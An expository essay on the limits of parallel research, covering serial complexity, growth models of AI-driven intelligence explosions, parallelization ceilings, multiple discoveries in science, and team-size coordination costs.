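Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a stricter definition of a problem that resists parallel work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies this definition to machine learning.

One model of parallel computation solves a problem with layers of simple logic gates. All the gates in a layer work at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before. A problem is parallel if it can be solved this way with the number of gates per layer growing no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, and the number of layers no faster than some fixed power of log n. For an input of a million bits, log n is only about 20, so a parallel method might need a few hundred layers instead of a million. A problem with no such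 method is inherently serial.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given its inputs and a diagram of its logic gates. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, because each gate's output depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Theorists have proved that if this problem is parallel, so is every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Most theorists think that some of those problems are not parallel, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues assume that this is true, and their conclusions about serial problems depend on that assumption.

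They prove two new results. The first concerns diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise over many steps. If a diffusion model's network has a fixed number of layers, then under the theorem's conditions it cannot solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited denoising steps. The second is that some sequential decision problems are inherently serial even when approximately optimal decisions are good enough.

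The Serial Scaling Hypothesis holds more broadly that progress on many important problems in machine learning, including mathematical reasoning and the simulation of physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. Guessing a whole sequence of events and checking all its steps at once does not get around this, because the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

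This helps explain why some experiments take a minimum time however many chips a laboratory has. A long physical simulation, for example, may have to run step by step. This limits how quickly one experiment can finish, but the theorems do not show how many experiments research needs in a row.

Research as a whole may not be an inherently serial problem. The theory describes how the difficulty of a precisely defined problem grows with the size of its input, and "find a better training method" is not precisely defined. As Liu and colleagues point out, the theory also concerns the hardest cases. Practical cases may be easier, and a parallel method may give a good enough approximation. Researchers usually want any method that works well, and they may be able to reach one by several routes, whereas a circuit has only one correct output.

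An inherently serial problem can still allow a large speedup. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Computing one cell's state after 1,000 steps in the obvious way takes about a million updates. The steps must happen in order, but all the updates within a step can happen at once. W is therefore about a million and D is 1,000, so enough workers could do the job about a thousand times as fast as one.

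## Whether parallel research has a ceiling

Jones's equation, which describes research as a whole, sets no minimum time, unlike the critical path of a single research programme. Suppose 1,000 researchers can double the quality of a company's AI software in a year. A year contains 105,120 five-minute periods, so by the equation, doubling it in five minutes would take 105,120^(1/λ) times as many researchers, or about 11 billion times as many at λ = 0.5. This multiple grows as λ falls, but it is finite for any λ above zero.

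Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds.

The argument for a ceiling has five steps:

1. Researchers have to develop and test an improvement before anyone can rely on it.
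2. With the tools available at a given time, this work includes steps that take a minimum time, however many people help.
3. Researchers can't avoid these steps by trying every possibility at once, because there are too many.
4. At any given time, therefore, there is a pace of progress that no number of researchers can exceed.
5. Jones's equation has no such maximum, so it must be wrong when the number of researchers is large enough.

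This argument is convincing for five minutes, which is too short for most training runs. It is much less conclusive for a month or a year, because it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Past data don't show that either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that economists have checked these growth models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Returns could also fall steeply without ever reaching a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, leaving later recruits with tasks that are harder to divide. It offers an equation in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 900,000 would then only double the growth rate, whereas a constant λ of 0.5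 would multiply it by 30. Under the logarithmic equation, multiplying the growth rate by 1,000 would take 1,000^1,000 researchers, so in practice the equation is hard to distinguish from one with a ceiling.

### Parallelization technology

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), Trammell proposed adding another input to the growth models, which he called "parallelization technology". It consists of the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. One example would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at the same time. Another is software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

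In this proposal, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for using it in parallel. In simplified notation, with P for the largest effort that current tools can use,

effective effort = min(R, P)

If P is 10,000 researchers, a laboratory that grows from 5,000 to 10,000 speeds up as Jones's equation predicts. Growing from 10,000 to a million adds no further speed until somebody raises P, which is a research problem with the same limits.

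Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that raw effort has been the scarcer input. If so, economists have estimated λ and β from periods when the ceiling had no effect, and their estimates don't indicate where it is.

An earlier version of the proposal had a gradual limit. It combined research effort with the level of software, A, in a CES function, a formula that economists use for inputs that can replace each other only to some extent. In its simplest form,

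effective effort = (R^ρ + A^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

At ρ = −1 this equals R·A/(R + A). If A is 100, then 100 units of raw effort count as 50, 1,000 as 91, and 10,000 as 99, and no amount counts as more than 100.

The ceiling in this formula rises in proportion to A, and so does the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. The formula therefore limits what a sudden surge of researchers can do, but it doesn't change whether progress accelerates in the long run. In the 2026 proposal, the ceiling can rise more slowly than the number of researchers, which can also change the long-run outcome.

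### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

Without a ceiling, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β) once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If λ is larger than β, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

Forecasters use past growth rates to judge whether λ exceeds β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, which it calculates as a spending-weighted average over researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from empirical evidence that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Some models also estimate timing.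 In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

A simple equation shows what a ceiling changes. It is an illustration and not Trammell's own model. Let A, R and P all equal 1 on the day AI takes over all AI research. From then on R equals A, because better software runs more researchers on the same chips, and P equals A^θ, where θ measures how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. Then

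dA/dt = a · A^(1−β) · min(A, A^θ)^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which for A above 1 is

a · A^(λ·min(1, θ) − β)

Progress accelerates only if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ·min(1, θ) > β. In the table, λ = 0.5, β = 0.2, and software initially improves at a rate of one doubling a year. Times are in years.

| θ | Kind of growth | Software 1,000 times better | Software a million times better | Singularity |
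|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | usual explosion | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | slower explosion | 6.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | ordinary exponential growth | 10.0 | 19.9 | never |
| 0.2 | slowing growth | 14.4 | 43.0 | never |

The top three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research effort, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier (θ between β/λ and 1 in the illustration), an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not indefinitely.

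The ratio of λ to β is 2.5 in every row, so past growth rates would look the same in all of them. A ratio below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed chips with or without a ceiling. But if there is a ceiling, a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the outcome also depends on θ, and hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises.

### How much a ceiling would matter

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than human ones, so replacing humans with AI could itself raise the ceiling a lot. In the illustration, suppose this one-time jump makes P ten times as large as R, and θ is 0.4. The ceiling then has no effect until software is 46 times better, after about 3.3 years. Growth is exponential from then on, at about three times its initial rate. Software becomes 1,000 times better after 4.7 years, half a year later than without a ceiling, and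 a million times better after 7.8 years, compared with 4.7 without a ceiling. A one-time jump cannot turn exponential growth into an explosion, but it can delay the difference between the two until after the period that most people care about.

A ceiling may exist but be too high to matter. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Forecasters who use these equations expect them to fail before the singularity, but an equation can be useful over a limited range. Even if Jones's equation fails for trillions of researchers, it may still hold for a hundred thousand.

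Ord also shows that growth can be extremely fast without a singularity. If dA/dt = A·log(A) and A starts at 2, A passes a million within three units of time and keeps accelerating, but it remains finite at all times.

Ord has a separate reason to doubt a singularity, based on the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to a better one. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements make a finite total, however large each one is. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. This argument would hold even if a million researchers could work together without duplication or overhead, since it depends only on how long each generation takes.

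Progress can also come from smarter researchers instead of more of them. Trammell accepts this, and notes that AI systems may develop better research taste much faster than people do. They also presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Ord points out that the usual equations describe growth in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence, so they may understate what is possible. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

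*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems becoming cheaper to run and more capable, and finds that neither improvement alone is enough for lasting acceleration. If AI systems become cheaper to run but not capable enough, progress slows because it has to wait for humans. If they become more capable but not cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers stops growing and progress can't keep accelerating. If this is right, greater intelligence could speed up research with any given number of researchers, but lasting acceleration would still require a growing number of them to work usefully in parallel.

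### Testing for a ceiling

Trammell proposes an experiment that could reveal a ceiling, in which larger and larger populations of agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time. Each doubling of the population should raise progress by the same proportion if λ is constant, but the gain should shrink towards zero if there is a ceiling.

A short period would help separate the two causes of slowing progress, because the remaining ideas would have little time to get harder. The number of chips also matters. When Zhou and colleagues had four agents train a general assistant, chips sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the chip-hours, so extra agents would mostly have had to wait for a chip. If an experiment adds agents without adding chips, researchers could therefore mistake a shortage of experiment compute for a limit on how many agents can work together.

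*AIRA_2* (2026), one of several smaller experiments of this kind, gave one, two, four and eight agents up to 72 hours and fitted a formula to their scores. The formula fits closely, but it assumes that the score approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. Enough agents would then get an almost perfect score in five minutes. Jones's equation has the same flaw. The good fit therefore isn't evidence against a ceiling.

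*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with one. The four agents raised the average best score by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but brought no gain on a task based on Karpathy's AutoResearch, the closest of the four tasks to the speedrun. Extra time helped little on the contest problem, where the parallel agents improved by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget. When neither more agents nor more time helps much, the agents may have run out of ideas rather than gotten in each other's way.

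*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tested the largest groups, with up to 100 agents on four tasks, but did only one to five runs at each size above ten. Dividing the agents into several separate teams worked better than putting them all in one team or having each work alone. This fits Trammell's view that the useful number of agents depends on how they are organized. That number may also depend heavily on the problem. *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends choosing it separately for each task, because some tasks divide into more useful directions than others.

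In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) concludes from experiments that parallel agents solve many problems faster but help much less on harder problems, where the gains may stop altogether. Naam extrapolates the measured curves to a billion agents and finds gains far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to doubt those models, but Naam acknowledges that the data are scarce, and curves measured on today's agents may not hold for better ones.

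*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* also proposes a test that needs no large population of agents. Researchers could check whether the improvements in the speedrun's records depend on each other, for example by adding each one separately to the original program. An improvement that works there could in principle have been found on the first day, alongside many others, whereas one that helps only after earlier changes probably had to come later. The test could still overstate how much people could have done in parallel, because a contributor may have thought of an improvement only after seeing how an earlier one worked.

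## Duplicated discoveries

A group of researchers can progress much more slowly than any limit on the pace of progress would allow, because its members keep making the same discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that two or more people make independently "multiples." For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876.

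In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by two or more people. They took the list as evidence that inventions are more or less inevitable, since an invention that several people make at once would have arrived even if one of them had not made it. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, notes that Ogburn and Thomas took their cases from histories of science and gave no rule for deciding when two inventions were the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that the list grouped different things under one name. For example, Samuel Morse's telegraph was a different machine from Cooke and Wheatstone's.

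Merton, who had collected 264 multiples with Elinor Barber, argued in 1961 that they are the normal case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for example, made many discoveries that nobody knew about, and other scientists later made them again. If several people are close to making each discovery, a field could lose many of its researchers without slowing down much, and would gain little from hiring more.

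### Price's calculation

Some multiples would occur by chance even if researchers had nothing in common. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. With research problems in place of apples, this is the earlier example in which 1,000 researchers cover about 632 of 1,000 ideas. The number follows because all 1,000 researchers miss any given problem with probability (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. If everyone who picks a problem solves it, then for N researchers and M problems,

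problems solved ≈ M · (1 − e^(−N/M))

| Researchers | Problems solved | Solved more than once | Gain from doubling the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 264 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 865 | 594 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 982 | 909 | 2% |

Doubling a group of 100 researchers nearly doubles the number of problems they solve, because they rarely solve the same one. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers increases the number solved by 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

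With 1,000 researchers, 42% of the solved problems are multiples, but 63% of the researchers share their problem with someone else. (Bikard's account of the model gives 63% as the share of problems.)

Psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts* summarizes two tests of Price's idea. In 1978 Simonton found that the Poisson distribution, which gives the number of problems with one solver, two solvers and so on, could predict almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A 1979 analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors also favored chance over the spirit of the times or individual genius. Simonton concluded that scientific progress is far from inevitable, because the model implies many discoveries that nobody makes.

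The chance model is a good reply to Ogburn and Thomas, since it shows that multiples can be common even when many discoveries are missed. It is weaker as a way to measure how many are missed, which we need to know to estimate how much extra researchers would add. The lists contain only discoveries with at least two discoverers, so a good fit shows only that the model gets the proportions of doubles, triples and larger multiples right. Several different chance processes give the same proportions but imply different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

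### Seeing what others are working on

Price compares researchers to apple pickers who can't see each other. If the researchers could divide the problems perfectly, the first thousand would solve them all, and the next thousand would add nothing until somebody found new problems.

Seeing only finished results helps less and takes time. Suppose 500 researchers each solve one problem a day for two days, and publish their results after the first day so that nobody repeats them on the second. They solve about 734 different problems, compared with 632 for 1,000 researchers who work the same total of person-days in a single day.

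Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes how the US patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months. The office had previously kept them secret until it granted them, which could take years. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that the change led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Some overlap may have remained because inventors don't search the records carefully, or for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

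Communication can also draw people to the same problems. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that their topics drifted further apart each year. Researchers who share a literature can see what others have already done, which helps them avoid repeating it, but they also get the same ideas about what to do next. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared board of results to stop AI agents from repeating each other's experiments, but the board could also lead the agents to the same ideas.

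Researchers also prefer some problems to others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 problems are each worth ten ordinary ones, and half of the researchers work on those 100. A group of 1,000 researchers then solves only 483 problems, but their total value is 1,377, compared with 1,201 if everyone had chosen at random. Doubling the group raises the value by only 16%, because the first 1,000 researchers had already solved nearly all the high-value problems.

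### Races in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, which makes duplication unusually easy to identify. Journals require the teams to deposit their structures in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later.

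Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive's dates to find races, in which a second team deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. The second team had therefore finished its work without seeing the first team's structure. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Excluding one winner per race, about 2.5% of all projects duplicated another team's result.

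In Price's model, a researcher has a 5% chance of working on the same problem as someone else when there are about 20 problems per researcher. Doubling the number of researchers would then increase the number of solved problems by 95%. Duplication at this rate could not bring λ close to the 0.2 or 0.5 estimated from economic data.

The true rate must be higher, because these races cover only the last few months of projects that can take years. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost later in the process, and often added more structures or studied what the protein does. A team that gave up before depositing anything would not appear in the archive.

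Races are also more common where the stakes are higher. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew about each structure before starting on it to predict how many citations it would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the finished structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

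Other teams later improved many of these rushed structures, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. Counts of simultaneous discoveries don't include this duplication, because the second experiment comes years after the first.

Scientists overestimate the risk of being beaten to a result. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a 27% chance of this happening between submitting a paper and publishing it, whereas Hill and Stein observed about 3%. Even a small risk per project adds up over many projects. In a 1966 survey by Warren Hagstrom, 63% of scientists reported that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and Clancy estimates from the same survey that the risk was around 2.5% per project. A scientist with 40 projects at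 that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

### Finding multiples through citations

Bikard developed a way to find simultaneous discoveries in many fields at once. When two teams share the credit for a discovery, later authors tend to cite both of their papers in the same parenthesis. Bikard started with the references in about 42,000 articles from 15 leading journals and looked for pairs of cited papers that had no author in common and came out at most one calendar year apart. For each pair, Bikard calculated

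overlap = articles citing both papers / articles citing at least one of them

and kept the 2,320 pairs with an overlap above 50%. A program then read the citing articles to check whether their authors consistently cited the two papers side by side. This produced 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams. A later version contains 10,927 pairs, and according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, it includes four measures of similarity, so that users can decide for themselves how alike two papers must be.

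These lists are useful for comparing what happens to the same idea in different places. Bikard found, for example, that when a company and a university made the same discovery, the company's team produced more than three times as many inventions based on it. The lists are much less useful for measuring how common duplication is. The larger list has one pair for every 2,700 papers in the medical database PubMed, but most papers have too few citations to qualify. The method also misses races in which the loser gave up or received little credit. Even the discovery of the opiate receptor, a well-studied multiple with four teams, fell just short of Bikard's threshold, with an average overlap of 47%.

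The rate for patents is even lower. Until 2013, if two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office held a proceeding to decide who had been first. Clancy compares 1,329 such decisions with about 6.3 million patents, which gives a rate of 0.02%. The 5% rate in structural biology is about 250 times higher, and much of the difference probably comes from what each method can detect.

Counts of known multiples can be too low, because many people stop working on a problem once they hear that someone has solved it. They can also make multiples seem more common than they are, because historians write mostly about important discoveries, which attract the most competitors. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year,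 it is only 12%. Merton's hypothesis may well hold for famous discoveries but not for most others.

### Two cases from 2026

AI companies have recently produced some prominent cases. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis, in work released on October 26, 2026.

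Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The company dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have learned the result from that release.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) expected researchers to make the same discovery independently when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and many of them turn to the same problem. The two refutations fit this description, since the question was famous and both companies had capable enough models at about the same time. Outsiders can't tell from these two cases how much of the companies' research overlaps, because they don't know what else the models were working on.

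The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how hard it is to establish that discoveries were independent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

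OpenAI's denial does not fully answer the complaint, because people can hear which method looks promising without seeing any of the work, and even that hint can save a lot of searching. To decide whether this was a multiple, one would need to know what people at OpenAI had heard and when, and to decide which results count as the same. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a different theorem on the same question, showing that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. Terence Tao discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

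### What duplication buys

Duplicated effort can be useful because it raises the chance that someone solves the problem. Merton objected to research funders who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication", because we usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many tried and failed. Suppose ten teams work on a problem and each has a 30% chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and on average three do. A historian who saw three discoverers might call two of them superfluous, but a funder who had supported only one team would have had a 70% chance of not getting a solution.

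Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which any competent scientist can be expected to solve. For harder problems, he thought there was a best number of teams, beyond which another team would hardly improve the chance of success. He did not know how to calculate that number.

A second discovery also makes other scientists more likely to notice the result, and it helps check whether the result is correct. In one of Hill and Stein's races, a team in Irvine released the structure of a protein complex two months before a team in Leiden. The Leiden team had used a different technique and found essentially the same arrangement, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone. Merton notes, though, that independent scientists have sometimes made the same mistake, so agreement is not proof. On average, the losing paper in a race still receives 44%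 of the pair's citations.

A second proof is less useful as a check when a computer has already verified the first, as it had for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the second proof can still be easier to understand or build on. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

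## Team size and the cost of coordination

Researchers could avoid much duplication by agreeing in advance who works on what, but reaching such agreements takes time. Software companies ran into this problem early. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law.

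Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, has three causes. Newcomers have to learn the project before they are useful, and the people who teach them have to stop their own work. The team has to divide the remaining work again. It also spends more time communicating because it is larger.

Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, or 20 person-months, and a manager adds ten more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team completes only 5 person-months of work. Redividing the work adds 2 person-months, which leaves 17. From the second month on, all 20 people are productive but spend an extra 20% of their time communicating, so they complete 16 person-months of work each month. They finish after 2.06 months, slightly later than the original ten would have.

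If six months of work had been left, the same recruits would have cut the time to about 4.6 months. Brooks's law applies to adding people near the end of a project and does not show that large teams are always slow. Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". A new copy of an AI system can read a project's files in minutes without taking up a colleague's time, which weakens the first cause but not the other two.

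### Counting communication links

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to n−1 others and each conversation involves two people. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

If everyone spends 1% of their time coordinating with each colleague, a group of n people does the useful work of n · (1 − 0.01(n − 1)) people working alone. Ten people do the work of 9.1, fifty do the work of 25.5, and a hundred do the work of one. Beyond about 50 people, each newcomer reduces the group's total output. Jones's equation cannot describe this decline when λ is zero or more, because extra researchers then never reduce output.

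Large organizations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 495 links, with 45 inside each team and 45 among the leaders. At 1% per link, the hundred people do the work of about 90. Larger organizations can add further levels by grouping the leaders in tens.

| People | Pairs | Links in a hierarchy | Longest route for a message, in links |
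|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 5 million | 11 |

In a hierarchy, messages take longer to arrive and pass through people who may shorten or misunderstand them. Leaders also spend time passing on other people's messages, and the figure of 90 doesn't include that time. Each relay has to wait for the one before, so a hierarchy saves working time but can lengthen the critical path.

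Modular design reduces the need to communicate. Engineers divide a program into parts and fix in advance how the parts exchange data, so each team can change its own part without consulting the others. But somebody has to choose the boundaries early, when little is known about the problem, and the other teams have to wait for that choice. Improvements that involve several parts also become harder to make.

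*From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015) describes evidence that modularity helps up to a point. A 2009 study by Adams and colleagues found a range of team sizes in which coordination effort grew more slowly than the team, probably because the team had split into modules. Above a critical size, coordination effort grew faster.

### The dispute over open-source software

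Open-source projects publish their code and record each set of changes as a "commit", so researchers can compare the output of thousands of programmers. Two groups at ETH Zurich used such records to study team size and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. Scholtes and colleagues found that output grew much more slowly than team size. The table gives both studies' main results, with total output proportional to team size raised to the exponent shown.

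| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, with 5 to 1,678 contributors | 58, each with more than 50 contributors |
| Measure of output | commits in 5 days | characters changed in 7 days |
| Who counts as the team | people who committed in the same 5 days | people who committed in the last 295 days |
| Exponent | about 1.33 | 0.14 |
| Output after doubling the team | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |

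An exponent of 0.14 for total output means that output per team member falls with an exponent of −0.86. Much of this fall occurs because the definition of a team includes people who did nothing in a given week. Output per active developer fell much more slowly, with an exponent of −0.36. The difference implies that the number of active people grew only with about the square root of team size. Many members of large projects are volunteers who contribute occasionally, so their absence is weak evidence about the cost of coordination.

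The method of Sornette and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it counts people only when they commit something. Before a release, for example, more people may contribute and each may also contribute more, even if neither causes the other. Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Each contribution may prompt others, for instance when somebody fixes an error in new code. Alternatively, a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In the second case, working in a larger group doesn't make anybody more productive.

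Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. Of their own 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and they concluded that their result holds only up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time.

*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. Sornette's method still found faster-than-proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method found slower-than-proportional growth in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects it could be applied to. The choice of projects therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

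Gut and Goldman also found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's group appears to have left out periods in which the relation between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed many of the weakest relations. Scholtes's group included the first days of each project, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which made small teams look very productive. Correcting both biases and using all the projects roughly halved the disagreement.

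*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) uses a more balanced sample of 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, and eight measures of output, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. When a team was twice as large, output per member was 13% to 21% lower, so total output was 58% to 74% higher. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.66 to 0.80.

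Gote and colleagues emphasize a larger drop of 22% to 30% per member, based on comparing teams with similar patterns of collaboration. The smaller drop is more useful for predicting what happens when a team grows, because people in larger teams usually also work with more colleagues. Either way, these exponents are well above the average λ of 0.2 that Sequeira and Neves found for research, but they are based on changes to code, and even a large change may add nothing to what anybody knows.

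The choice of tool for extracting data can also affect such results. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three influential studies of software teams with four different tools. Two of the conclusions held with every tool, but the third depended on the tool.

### Coordination loss and motivation loss

The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope and found that each person contributed less in a larger group. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, and it has two possible causes. Coordination loss occurs when people try just as hard but don't pull at the same moment or in the same direction. Motivation loss occurs when people try less hard, perhaps because nobody can tell who is pulling. Ringelmann thought coordination loss was the main cause.

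Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of motivation and coordination in 1974 by blindfolding volunteers and making them believe that others were pulling a rope with them. The volunteers pulled less hard even though they were pulling alone, which only a loss of motivation can explain.

Software records don't allow such a clean separation. Scholtes and colleagues tracked who edited whose code, as a rough measure of the need to coordinate. Output per member tended to fall most steeply in projects where these links between developers multiplied fastest. Gote and colleagues found that output was lower where developers made a larger share of their edits to other people's code. Both results suggest that coordination matters, but Scholtes and colleagues say that their data cannot measure motivation.

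The distinction matters for AI because AI workers need not lose motivation in a large group. Estimates from human teams combine motivation and coordination losses, so they may overstate the loss for AI. Coordination loss would remain, since two agents editing the same code still have to make their changes fit together.

### Team size and new ideas

Large teams might also do a different kind of research. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

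They used a disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If later papers cite the paper without its references, D is close to 1, and the paper has probably opened a new direction. If they always cite it together with its references, D is −1, and the paper has probably developed an existing idea.

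Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and accounted for subject. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions included computing and engineering, where researchers publish many results at conferences, which the data did not cover.

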